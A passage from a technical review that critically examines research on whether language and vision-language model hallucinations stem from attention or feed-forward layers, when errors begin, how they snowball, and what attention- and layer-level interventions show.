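Some of this result follows from arithmetic. The contributions of the attention and feed-forward layers add up to the change between the model's initial preference and its final one, so if a model starts out neutral and ends up wrong, at least one of the two totals has to be negative. In the ten wrong predictions, attention contributed +0.8 and all the feed-forward layers together −2.0, for a sum of −1.2. The result is still informative because the negative total came from the feed-forward layers rather than from attention.

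The other feed-forward layers fit this pattern less well. In correct predictions, all feed-forward layers together contributed only +1.7. Layers 16 to 22 contributed +8.4, so the others must have pushed towards the wrong answer by 6.7. In wrong predictions, the others pushed towards the right answer by 1.5. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which layers are counted.

It is also unclear whether a push towards the wrong answer comes from stored knowledge. Feed-forward layers have to turn visual evidence into a "yes" or a "no", and they could produce the wrong answer from a blurry shape. A language prior should be present even without the picture, so it would be much better evidence of stored knowledge if the model gave the same wrong answer when shown a blank image.

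*FADE* also tested whether weakening selected feed-forward layers reduces hallucinations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects. The share fell from 63.4% to 49.2% in the older InstructBLIP but rose from 29.2% to 31.0% in the newer InternVL3-8B. These inconsistent results suggest that late feed-forward layers are not the main source of false objects in all these models.

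### Associations that compete with the context

Stored knowledge includes word associations as well as facts. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that places the user in a forest, mentions a trunk and asks whether it is an automobile part. A model answered yes, apparently following the common association between "trunk" and "car" instead of using the word "forest". In another example, a prompt about a technology entrepreneur called Elon Ganor led the model to Elon Musk.

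Their method combines several interpretability techniques to draw a network of concepts for each layer, with a strength for every link. It then calculates

strength of context = strength of correct contextual links / strength of all active links

If the link from "trunk" and "forest" to "tree" has a strength of 0.2 and the link from "trunk" to "car" has a strength of 0.6, the first link's share of the total is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Models with a lower average share hallucinated more, with a correlation of −0.863.

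The correlation is strong, but the measure is close to circular, because calculating it requires knowing which links are correct. When a model answers that the trunk is a car part, its internal states will almost inevitably have a strong link to "car" by the last layer, which is the one the measure uses. The link could therefore reflect the error rather than cause it.

Bhatia and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in model quality alone could produce a negative correlation, because they expect models with poor internal representations both to hallucinate more and to give their tracing method weaker signals. They say they have not causally isolated the two kinds of pathway, and they don't claim that associations reside only in feed-forward layers or context only in attention. Their examples illustrate well how a stored association might override the context, but the correlation doesn't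 show how often that happens.

### Graphs and tables

*Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit comparison of attention and feed-forward failures. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat questions about films, each with up to 20 facts from a database, always including those needed to answer. The facts were written as text, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001".

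Their attention score is the share of attention on facts that directly connect the question to the correct answer, minus the share on all other facts. They interpret a high score as a sign that the model is taking a shortcut, giving too little attention to the surrounding context. For their alignment score, they compare the vector for each answer token near the end of the network with a vector for each supplied fact, and keep the highest cosine. A low score means the answer resembles none of the facts.

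In 5,000 one-step questions, hallucinated answers had slightly higher attention scores and lower alignment scores on average. Both relationships were weak. The correlation with correctness was −0.05 for attention and 0.15 for alignment, so alignment accounted for about 2% of the variation. The researchers then split the answers into four groups and repeated the analysis on two-step questions and on tables. The hallucination rates were:

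| Attention to direct facts | Alignment with facts | One-step questions | Two-step questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

In all three tasks, answers with low alignment were hallucinated more often, whether attention to the direct facts was high or low. The effect of attention was less consistent. Among answers with low alignment, high attention went with fewer hallucinations on one-step questions but three times as many on two-step questions. The two attention groups differed very little on one-step questions, where their average scores correspond to about 85% and 88% of attention on the direct facts.

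In these results, models often gave most of their attention to the "direct facts", which contain the correct answer, and still answered incorrectly. This doesn't fit the idea that hallucinating models ignore their source, and it agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that attention usually reaches the right passage.

Li and colleagues attribute the alignment failures to feed-forward layers and conclude that the model reverts to stored knowledge. Their measure doesn't support either claim. The vector near the end of the network contains the output of every earlier attention head and feed-forward layer, so it can't show which of them failed. The study also never measures what the model had stored. A film title recalled from training would lower the alignment score if it resembled none of the supplied facts, but an invented title or a refusal could also lower it. The study's word-matching test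 would count the refusal as a hallucination.

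## Does the change come before the false word or after it?

If a model shifts from its source to stored knowledge, it may do so before or after the false word. The error may already be determined once the model has read the prompt, or something may change while it writes, shortly before the false word. Or nothing may change until the model has written the false word, which then alters what follows. In that case, low attention to the source would be a result of the error, not its cause.

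Some evidence supports each possibility. The prompt affects the risk of an error but often doesn't determine whether one occurs. Some signals differ before a false word, though mostly in studies with weak controls. Experiments that replace a false fact show that it affects later errors. None of these studies shows that reliance on the source falls before the false word.

### What averages hide

An average over a whole answer mixes tokens from before and after the error, so very different histories can produce the same number. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the 41st is false:

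| When the change happens | Attention to the source | Average |
|---|---|---|
| On reading the prompt | 0.38 throughout | 0.38 |
| Before the false word | 0.5 for 20 tokens, 0.3 for 60, then 0.5 for 20 | 0.38 |
| After the false word | 0.5 for 40 tokens, then 0.3 for 60 | 0.38 |

Measuring attention at the false word itself doesn't always solve the problem. A transformer produces "1937" while processing the token before it. It then takes "1937" as input and computes attention weights for that position, so those weights can't have caused the false word.

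### Does the prompt settle the outcome?

One way to find out is to run the same prompt many times. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) drew 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts and sorted them by checking their words against lists of right and wrong answers. Akarlar calls a prompt "bifurcating" if at least two completions are correct and at least two are hallucinated. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", three completions gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, and 17 gave Yangon.

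Of the 61 prompts, 27 were bifurcating, including 13 of the 14 that contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". The same bifurcating prompt led to correct answers in some runs and hallucinations in others. Every run of a prompt starts from the same internal state, so this difference must come from the random choice of tokens. On other prompts, chance made almost no difference. For example, all 20 completions about the invented Treaty of Borgovia were hallucinated.

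Akarlar also trained a probe to predict each prompt's hallucination rate from the model's state at the last prompt token. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.776, but most of this came from differences between types of prompt. Within types, the correlation was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for false premises, and 0.45 for factual questions, though the last figure came from only 14 prompts and was not statistically significant. The probe seems to detect that a prompt belongs to a type that often leads to hallucination, rather than that the model has already settled on an error.

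In most bifurcating prompts, correct and hallucinated runs had clearly different next-token probabilities after the first generated token. Akarlar interprets this as early commitment to a trajectory. In the Myanmar example, however, the first token is already part of a city's name, so the probabilities differ because the two runs now contain different text. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of this divergence, not its cause.

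Akarlar used activation patching on eight bifurcating prompts to test whether a run could still switch between a correct answer and a hallucination. Just after the first token, Akarlar replaced the state of one layer in a correct run with the state from a hallucinated run, or the reverse. At the most effective layer, a hallucinated state turned 87.5% of correct runs into hallucinations, while a correct state corrected at most 33.3% of hallucinated runs. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that a model can easily start hallucinating but has difficulty stopping.

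The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. When the model answered again without any patch, only 10.4% of its completions were correct, so it already tended to give other answers. The control patches all went into hallucinated runs. Patching a correct run with a state from another correct run would have been a useful control for the other direction. Without it, it isn't clear how much of the 87.5% came from the hallucinated state and how much from the model's usual tendencies or the disturbance caused by patching.

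The correction rates are also noisy, because each is based on 24 trials. In three separate experiments, the same patch at layer 20, just after the first token, corrected 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of runs. Patching four steps in a row corrected 33.3%. Akarlar takes the rise from 12.5% to 33.3% as evidence that escape requires sustained intervention, but chance could account for much of it.

The prompts did not include a source document, so the results say nothing directly about whether the model ignored one.

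### Signals before the false word

*HALMES* looks for warning signs in the text that leads up to an error. The researchers had two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, describe 5,000 photographs. For each object noun, they recorded attention from the start of the caption to the token just before the noun, so a false noun couldn't affect the attention recorded for it.

Attention was more spread out before hallucinated nouns than before real ones, and the difference grew as the noun approached. Attention to the image was lower in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep ones. The ratio of attention on generated text to attention on the image was also lower before hallucinated nouns, whereas it should have been higher if the models were simply turning from the image and relying increasingly on their own text.

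That ratio is hard to interpret, though, because, like the lookback ratio, it uses average attention per generated token. It therefore tends to fall as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated nouns tend to come late. *HALMES* aligns its measurements by distance from the noun, not by position in the caption, so position could explain part of the difference.

The way the researchers selected nouns may add to this problem. After the first hallucinated noun in a caption, they dropped all real nouns, because the error might have affected the later text, but they kept any further hallucinated nouns. For example, if a caption mentions a dog, a phone, a chair and a lamp, in that order, and the picture has no phone or lamp, the chair is dropped and the lamp is kept, even though the text before "lamp" includes the false word "phone". Some of the apparent warning signs could therefore be effects of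 an earlier error. This selection also makes the hallucinated nouns appear later in the captions, on average, than the real ones. Keeping only the first hallucinated noun in each caption would have avoided the effects of earlier errors.

Even so, the signal has some practical use. A classifier trained on these features had an AUROC of about 0.91 for both models. The researchers used it to decide when to apply contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions with those from an impaired version and favours words that are less likely under the impaired version. When the classifier chose the steps, 12.3% of the objects mentioned were hallucinated, averaged over five such methods on 100 images. The figure was 13.1% when contrastive decoding ran at every step and 14.6% when it ran at a random 70% of steps. The classifier also triggered it at about 70% of steps, so the choice of steps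 made a difference. But because the classifier flags most steps, it can't show when an error begins.

Shukla and Kira (2026) report in *SAGE* that 88.4% of hallucination errors in image descriptions occur within five tokens after an attention sink. They suggest that sinks mark the points where a model finishes describing one thing and starts on another, and that the description is more likely to stop being based on the image there.

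However, they identify sinks from a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions rather than from the attention each token receives. They also don't report how many correct words come within five tokens of a sink. If every seventh token were on the list, five of every six other tokens (83%) would be within range. Captions are full of phrases like "a bowl, a spoon and a cup", in which nouns follow commas and conjunctions whether or not the objects are there. The 88.4% figure may therefore reflect sentence structure more than attention.

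Shukla and Kira also compared two schedules for their remedy, which adjusts attention to the image. With LLaVA-1.5, 21.3% of captions contained a hallucinated object when they applied the remedy at sinks, compared with 39.4% when they applied it every ten tokens. This suggests that timing matters, but if punctuation and conjunctions occur more than once every ten tokens, they also applied the remedy more often when they applied it at sinks.

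### Models that keep looking at the image

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, tracked Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to images while it reasoned step by step through 2,000 questions about them. When the model went on to answer correctly, this attention started high and fell quickly. Before incorrect answers, it started lower but fell more slowly, so it was higher in the later stages. The researchers call this pattern a "prolonged but ineffective" dependence on the image.

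The extra attention to the image later in the answer contradicts the idea that a model stops attending to its source as it goes wrong, but it may come too late to explain the errors. In 270 answers that the researchers examined separately, the mistaken passages were mostly in the first fifth of the text. The extra attention could therefore be a response to an earlier mistake, or a sign that the question was hard. The lower attention at the start fits the hypothesis better, because most errors begin there. But the study compared different questions, and a confusing image could cause both the unusual attention and the wrong answer.

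Deng and colleagues also measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which reflects how uncertain the model is about its next word rather than how widely it spreads its attention. At the first hallucinated token in 763 hallucinated answers, entropy rose by an average of 0.245 from the previous step, compared with 0.012 at randomly chosen tokens in 465 correct answers. Differences before the first hallucinated token were much smaller, and entropy fell sharply at the token after it.

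The false token can't have caused this rise, because the model computes the probabilities before it picks the token. But a random token is a poor comparison, because many tokens are easy to predict, such as "of" after "in front", while a hallucination usually begins with a word that carries information. Uncertainty probably rises at such words in correct answers too. The researchers say their results show an association and don't establish that entropy spikes cause hallucinations.

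### Errors that lead to more errors

Once a model generates a false word, that word becomes part of its input for the next one. In 2024, Zhang, Press and colleagues named the further errors this can cause "hallucination snowballing". They found that after an early wrong answer, models generated supporting claims that the same models labelled false when tested on those claims separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one false claim follows another in long answers that models wrote without a source. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. The ratio was highest in the largest model, where about 29% of the claims after a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one. The ratio stayed above 1 when the comparison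 included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, so differences between easy and hard topics don't fully explain it. But neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, and a model that knows little about someone's childhood may get several facts about it wrong without one error causing the next.

Chakrabarti also tracked what happens after the first unsupported claim begins. The model's uncertainty spiked and then fell by half within a single token, much like the spike that Deng and colleagues found. Its disagreement with a larger model lasted longer. The paper measures disagreement about each candidate word as

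δ = log(probability in the smaller model / probability in the larger model)

If the smaller model gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the larger model gives it 0.1, δ is 1.39. Both the average of δ and its spread across candidate words took three to five tokens to fall by half. The smaller model can therefore become confident again while its probabilities still differ from the larger model's.

In another experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted the smaller model's word probabilities to reduce the spread of δ without changing its average. Doing this only between the end of one unsupported claim and the start of the next prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, so the first error does not make the second inevitable. But the method uses the larger model to evaluate every candidate word, so some of the improvement may come from that model's better knowledge.

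A more direct test is to change the first error and see what happens to the later ones. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) did this with 111 answers that three models gave to questions about obscure facts. Each answer made a false claim and then built on it. They replaced the false claim with the correct fact and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

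A different wrong fact worked about as well as the correct one, so this is weaker evidence for snowballing than it looks. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both versions, 60.8% had no later errors after the new wrong fact and 54.6% after the correct fact, a difference that chance could easily explain. When asked for each fact separately, the models got only 2 of 111 right, so they also did not seem to be suppressing the truth to stay consistent.

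The result therefore shows that later text depends on the fact the model has stated, but not that a false fact is especially harmful. The improvement may also be exaggerated, because the researchers chose answers in which the model had already built on an error. The starting rate was bound to be high, and almost any change might have lowered it. Sadi and colleagues note that some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that the model happened to produce less often after new text.

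In another experiment, they showed that transformers readily repeat false statements in their input. They hid a falsehood in a 31-line text, after two worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text. Pythia-2.8B, a small open transformer, repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases, even though it had answered correctly without the text. This falsehood was in the prompt rather than the model's own answer, but a transformer attends to both in the same way. Snowballing may therefore happen because the model relies too much on the context once it includes a mistake.

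### Separating a cause from an aftermath

To test for an early shift, researchers could stop each answer just before the first word that might be false. In the bridge example, they would collect many summaries that have reached "The bridge opened in" without an error and sample the next word repeatedly from each one. Continuations of the same summary start from identical attention weights, so they would need to compare different summaries of similar length. If "1937" appeared more often after summaries where the model attended less to the document, the difference in attention would have come before the error. That difference could still be a symptom of something else, such as a confusing earlier sentence.

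To test whether the change comes after the false word, researchers would have to keep everything before the year the same and change only the year. They would insert "1932" in one copy and "1937" in another, then measure attention to the document over the next few sentences. A third copy with another wrong year, such as "1950", would show whether the effect depends on a particular stored association or occurs with any conflict with the document. Sadi and colleagues used this kind of control, but they counted later errors instead of measuring attention.

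## What happens when researchers alter attention or feed-forward layers?

Models often follow their source more closely when researchers strengthen attention to it or weaken feed-forward layers. But these changes can reduce errors whatever their cause, so their success doesn't show that the errors came from stored knowledge. Patching and masking experiments provide better evidence about the cause, and they suggest that models often hallucinate while relying on their input, either by misreading an image or by following a false statement in the question.

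### What each intervention can show

In the bridge example, a document gives 1932 and the model writes 1937. If researchers increased the model's attention to the document and the model then wrote 1932, that would show it can use the document's date, but the original error could still have had any of several causes.

Researchers could also damp the feed-forward layers by multiplying their activity by a number below one. If 1937 disappears from the output, those layers helped produce it, though they may have been processing a date from the document rather than retrieving a stored one.

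Masking part of the document, such as a sentence about a second bridge, tests whether the answer depended on that part. Activation patching copies internal states from one run to another. It can locate the components that make one run produce 1932 and another 1937, but the interpretation of the result depends on how the two inputs differ.

### Damping feed-forward layers

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a narrow band of middle-to-late feed-forward layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was more active when an answer contradicted the document. They measured a layer's activity as the share of its neurons with a value above zero, averaged over the answer. Damping these layers made such answers less likely.

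The researchers see this as causal evidence, but they compared the damped model only with the unaltered one, and only on contradictory answers. Damping might make any answer less likely. The evidence would be more convincing if they had also shown that the document's answer gained probability, or lost less than the contradictory answers did.

The comparison of activity also has a problem. To build their dataset, Huang and colleagues asked the model each question several times without a document and kept its most frequent answer. They labelled the answer faithful if it agreed with the document and unfaithful if it didn't. Both groups therefore consist of answers that the model can give from memory, so the extra activity may be a sign that the remembered answer is wrong rather than that the model is relying more on memory.

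After damping the layers, ParamMute also fine-tunes the model to give the document's answer and to make that answer more probable with the document than without it. Any improvement could therefore come from the damping, the fine-tuning or both.

AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), the remedy by Sun and colleagues, alters copying heads and late feed-forward layers at the same time, so an improvement doesn't show which change caused it.

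### CoDA's changes to attention

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, put the main fault in attention. They argue that heads carry too little information from the document, which lets the feed-forward layers dominate. Their method first chooses which layers to alter, using ReDeEP's context and knowledge scores. It normalises the scores and adds them up from the first layer to layer l:

cumulative ratio = Σ knowledge scores / Σ (knowledge scores + context scores)

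The ratio at each layer is the sum of the knowledge scores up to that layer divided by the sum of the knowledge and context scores up to that layer. If three layers have knowledge scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and context scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.31 to 0.42. Shi and colleagues compared this ratio in hallucinated and factual tokens. The difference was near zero in early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. They multiplied the difference at each layer by that layer's average ratio and selected the layers with the highest products.

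This selection has the same weakness as ReDeEP's context score, which falls whenever a word doesn't resemble the document, whatever caused the error. The ratio is also cumulative, so a gap that appears in one layer can persist in later layers even if nothing further goes wrong there.

While the model writes, CoDA finds the document tokens that receive the most attention in the selected layers and uses them as anchors. In each head, it compares every token's value vector, which holds the information the head would copy from that token, with the anchors' value vectors. It scales the similarity, S, to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's attention weight by

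w = α + (2 − 2α) · σ(τ(S − 0.5))

where α sets the minimum weight and τ sets how sharply the weight changes. With α at 0.5 and τ at 10, for example, CoDA multiplies attention by 1.49 for the most similar tokens and by 0.51 for the least similar, and leaves it unchanged at a similarity of 0.5.

Shi and colleagues compared CoDA with other methods by context recall, which measures how well a model's answers match those in the documents. The results on three of their six datasets were:

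| Method | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 60.34 | 60.27 | 61.80 |
| ReDeEP's remedy | 68.40 | 65.12 | 61.15 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 70.92 | 61.96 | 59.60 |
| KAFT, another fine-tuning method | 69.52 | 65.09 | 62.32 |
| ParamMute | 71.06 | 65.24 | 60.89 |
| CoDA | 73.09 | 68.62 | 63.10 |

The paper's table lists the second row as ReDeEP, which is a detector, so it presumably refers to AARF, ReDeEP's remedy. CoDA beat plain RAG by almost 13 points on HotpotQA but by little more than one on TriviaQA, where ParamMute and the method listed as ReDeEP did slightly worse than plain RAG. Other methods narrowly beat CoDA on TriviaQA and NQ, although the paper describes it as the best method on all six datasets. All the models were from the Llama family.

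Damping seems to contribute little to ParamMute's score. Without damping any layers, standard fine-tuning came within 0.14 points of ParamMute on HotpotQA, and KAFT came within 0.15 points on NewsQA.

Better context recall doesn't necessarily mean that the model used less stored knowledge, because a wrong answer may match neither the document nor the model's memory. Shi and colleagues also report memory recall, which measures how well the answers match the model's answers without a document. The memory recall scores labelled in their chart range from 4.0 to 14.4, while plain RAG's context recall was 22 to 47 points short of perfect. So many of the answers that didn't match the document probably didn't match the stored answer either, and some may have been correct answers in different words.

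### Two explanations for one kind of remedy

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Context Anchoring*, have a different explanation. They suggest that heads often attend to the right tokens, but that the information they copy is too weak to compete with what the feed-forward layers add. Their method therefore leaves the attention weights alone and enlarges the value vectors of tokens in the context, multiplying each by

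1 + γ · ln(1 + eˢ)

where s is the raw attention score, before the step that makes the weights sum to one. With γ at 0.04, a token with a score of 3 has its vector enlarged by 12%.

They tested the method on NQ-Swap, which replaces key names in passages so that the passages conflict with what models have learned. Llama-3-8B followed the altered passage on 64.5% of questions, up from 60.6%. The larger Llama-3-70B improved from 76.1% to 77.5%. Stronger amplification made results worse, and the smaller model fell to 52.1% with γ at 0.12.

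The two methods are based on different explanations but do nearly the same thing, because a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the length of its vector. If the weight is 0.2 and the length is 1, CoDA could raise the weight to 0.3, or Zhao and colleagues' method could lengthen the vector to 1.5, and the contribution would be 0.3 either way. (CoDA's formula doesn't rescale the weights afterwards to sum to one.) The methods choose tokens differently, and CoDA also weakens some. But neither method's success shows whether heads had given the right tokens too little attention or had copied too weak a signal from them.

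An intervention can correct an error without acting on its cause. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 1932, a score of 3 and the wrong answer, 1937, a score of 4. Adding 1.5 to the score for 1932 will correct the model's answer, whether 1937 got its score from a stored association or from a sentence in the input about another bridge.

### Boosting attention to the image

Many methods for reducing hallucination in vision-language models increase attention to the image. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, found that this reduced hallucination but shortened captions, while increasing attention to text had the opposite effects. The shorter captions could explain part of the benefit, since words later in a caption are more often false.

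Their own method, Owl, computes the next word twice, once with attention shifted towards the image and once with it shifted towards the text. It then favours words that do better in the first case:

score = (1 + λ) · log p(image-favouring) − λ · log p(text-favouring)

The researchers set λ to 0.2. Suppose the image-favouring version gives "racket" a probability of 0.5 and "football" 0.4, while the text-favouring version gives them 0.3 and 0.6. Owl then makes "racket" 1.5 times as likely as "football", up from 1.25 times in the image-favouring version alone.

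With LLaVA-1.5, Owl reduced the share of captions containing a hallucinated object from 47.4% to 26.2%, while average caption length fell from 108.7 to 98.4. PAI, an earlier method that boosts attention to the whole image, left more hallucinations (31.8%) despite shorter captions (85.2), so length can't explain all of Owl's advantage. However, the paper reports the best of 20 runs, so a typical run would probably show worse results.

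In *See Only When Needed*, Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that boosting all image patches equally also strengthens irrelevant parts of the image. Their method, CAI, intervenes only in late layers, and only when the logit lens shows the model is uncertain about the next word. It then boosts each image patch in proportion to its similarity to the current token. With changes to attention alone, CAI reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object from 56.6% to 43.6%, compared with 54.8% for PAI's uniform boost.

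This supports selective intervention, but CAI changes both where and when the boost occurs, so the comparison doesn't show which change matters. Lei and colleagues also tuned CAI's settings but ran PAI with its defaults. PAI's full version, which also compares predictions with and without the image, reduced the share only from 56.6% to 54.0% in their test, but from 47.4% to 31.8% in a test by Yu and colleagues and from 49.8% to 29.8% in one by Wang and colleagues. The benefit of a uniform boost seems to depend heavily on the setup.

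CAI also misses errors that the model makes confidently. In one example, the model mentioned a plane that wasn't in the picture, but its uncertainty stayed below the threshold, so CAI did not intervene. A model may well be confident when a strong prior overrides the image, so CAI could miss the errors that the hypothesis describes.

### Is too little attention to the image the problem?

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) objects that when boosting attention to the image reduces hallucinations, researchers often treat this as proof that the model had attended too little to the image. Attention weights sum to one, so increasing attention to the image reduces attention to something else, and that reduction could be why hallucinations decrease.

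They tested this by moving attention between three parts of the input: the image, the text of the question, and the system tokens, which are everything before the image. According to earlier work, system tokens often receive over 70% of a model's attention, much of it through attention sinks. Chan and colleagues altered the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked it yes-or-no questions, which it tends to answer with "yes" too often. The accuracy on two benchmarks, in percent, was:

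| Change to attention | HallusionBench | MME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.64 | 78.98 |
| Remove attention to system tokens | 45.74 | 78.90 |
| Move it from text to image | 47.21 | 78.18 |
| Move it from system tokens to image | 51.52 | 66.39 |
| Move it from system tokens to text | 58.04 | 61.25 |

Moving attention to the question worked best on five of the six benchmarks, though by a tiny margin on one of them. On the sixth, MME, it did the most harm. These results suggest that too little attention to the image was not the main problem, because moving attention there should then have helped most.

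Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to system tokens encourages the model to rely on a coarse impression of its input. Such an impression is enough for many MME questions, such as identifying a landmark, but not for questions that depend on small details.

A simpler possibility is that the intervention makes the model answer "no" more often. When the researchers divided the system tokens' attention between image and text, the share of "yes" answers on HallusionBench fell from 89.8% to 59.6%, closer to the correct 42.2%. On MME, it fell from 42.3% to 29.0%, further from the correct 50%. A general shift towards "no" would raise accuracy on the first benchmark and lower it on the second, even if the model got no better at using the image or the question.

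The researchers also counted how often the model correctly answered both questions in a matched pair, where one answer is "yes" and the other "no". On HallusionBench, this rose from 9.8% to 19.1%. But making the model more likely to say "no" to every question could also cause this increase. For example, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0.6 when it is "no". It then answers "yes" to both questions, and lowering both probabilities by 0.2 makes both answers correct.

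### Masking the regions that the model attended to

Wang and colleagues masked the part of the image that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to when it hallucinated an object. Across 500 images, about two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, which suggests that the model was using the image when it made those errors. The researchers attributed them to visual uncertainty, such as mistaking a round, ceramic-looking area for a bowl. They attributed the remaining third to a contextual prior, such as the expectation that a kitchen has a microwave.

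The first group may be too large, because Wang and colleagues don't report what happens when they cover the same number of random patches. If that removed 40% of the hallucinations, for example, covering any patches could account for much of the two thirds. The second group is also hard to interpret, because the rest of the kitchen is still visible after masking. The model could be using the image to recognise a kitchen and a prior to add the microwave.

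Their remedy treats the two groups differently. For visual uncertainty, it keeps the caption written from the masked image. For contextual priors, it also applies the logit lens to the most attended patch and adds the result to the model's scores for the next word. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.8% to 26.8%. On another benchmark, AMBER, the model still mentioned about 51% of the objects that were present, so the improvement didn't come only from describing fewer objects.

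### Heads that follow a false premise

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used patching to find out which attention heads cause a particular kind of error. They gave five vision-language models questions with a false premise, such as a question that mentions a dog when the picture shows a cat. Each question also had a neutral version about the same picture. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer:

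hallucination advantage = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer)

They then replaced one head's output in the false-premise run with its output in the neutral run. For example, if the false answer has a probability of 0.6 before patching and the true one 0.2, the false answer's log-probability advantage is 1.10. If patching a head makes the two answers equally likely, the advantage falls to 0, which means the head was driving the hallucination. If the advantage rises instead, the head was suppressing the hallucination.

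In averages over 256 examples, every model had both driving and resisting heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. The total effect of the driving heads was about 1.5 times that of the resisting heads. Resistance was concentrated in fewer heads, with the top five providing 27% of it on average, compared with 14% for the top five driving heads.

The researchers then switched off each group while the models answered 500 new questions. The models hallucinated less without the driving heads and more without the resisting heads. Switching off the same number of random heads made little difference. The random heads came from all layers, though, so heads from the same layers as the driving heads would have been a better control.

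Switching off the driving heads also reduced hallucination on questions with false premises about attributes and relationships. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 44.4% to 22.4% for false objects, from 65.4% to 33.0% for false attributes, and from 67.6% to 47.7% for false relationships.

This is strong evidence that particular heads contribute to these errors, but it doesn't show that the models relied on stored knowledge. The false premise is in the question, so a model that accepts it is still relying on its input, with one part of the input overriding another. The two runs differ only in the question, so patching finds heads that respond to the premise, and these don't necessarily neglect the image.

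Jiang and colleagues also built a remedy, MACI, which switches off the driving heads only when a classifier detects a conflict from the resisting heads' activity. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, hallucination fell to 26.2%, while accuracy on neutral questions fell only from 71.9% to 70.0%. In the older LLaVA-7B, hallucination fell from 86.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 63.4% to 56.9%. The driving heads in that model may help it answer ordinary questions, or the classifier may often detect conflicts that aren't there.

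### An experiment that could identify the cause

The same method could test the hypothesis directly if the two runs differed in the model's stored knowledge instead of in the question. Researchers would start with ordinary errors by an unaltered model, which in the bridge example would be summaries that were correct up to "The bridge opened in" and then continued with 1937. They would also check that the model favours 1937 without the document.

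For comparison, they would change the bridge's name to one that the model knows nothing about and leave everything else the same. If the model still wrote 1937, a stored association with the name could not be the whole cause, and deleting any mention of a second bridge would be the next test. If it now wrote 1932, the researchers could copy parts of this successful run into the failed one and measure

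recovery = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

where each term is log p(1932) − log p(1937) in that run. Suppose 1932 and 1937 have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 in the failed run, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the successful one. If a patch changes the failed run's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2, recovery is 0.67.

If the heads had failed to fetch the date from the document, copying their outputs should restore 1932. If they had fetched it and a stored association then overrode it, their outputs should already be similar in the two runs, so copying them should change little. In that case, copying the outputs of late feed-forward layers should restore 1932. The feed-forward test can't distinguish the two explanations alone, because those layers also process what the heads have fetched, so copying their outputs could restore the date in either case.

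An attention head can also carry stored knowledge. An early feed-forward layer might retrieve 1937 while processing the bridge's name, and a head might then copy it to the position where the year appears. The researchers would therefore have to patch what heads copy from the name separately from what they copy from the date.

Researchers would also need to rule out that the patch simply disrupts the model. As one control, they could patch other heads in the same layers. As another, they could take the patch from a run in which the document gives 1950. If the model then wrote 1950, the patch must have carried the document's date and not just suppressed 1937.

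## Is the computation compressed during hallucination?

There is little evidence that a model's computation becomes compressed when it hallucinates. One small study found slightly more concentrated activity in hallucinated answers, but several others found signs of more varied or less settled activity. The question is hard to answer partly because "compressed" can mean at least five things:

| Meaning | What it would look like |
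|---|---|
| Fewer directions | Hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) vary in fewer independent ways |
| Fewer features | Fewer recognisable concepts are active inside the model |
| Shorter or narrower paths | A word depends on fewer steps, nearer tokens or a few dominant features |
| Early settling | The eventual word takes the lead in an early layer, and the model is sure of it |
| Lost facts | The weights can't hold every fact from training exactly |

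Directions, features, paths and settling can all change from word to word, but which facts are lost stays the same because the weights don't change while the model generates text.

### Do hidden states vary in fewer directions?

Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of vectors varies in. Researchers find the main directions of variation and calculate p, the share of the total variance along each one. Then

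effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p)

The effective rank is 4 if four directions share the variance equally, and 1 if one direction has all of it. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6.

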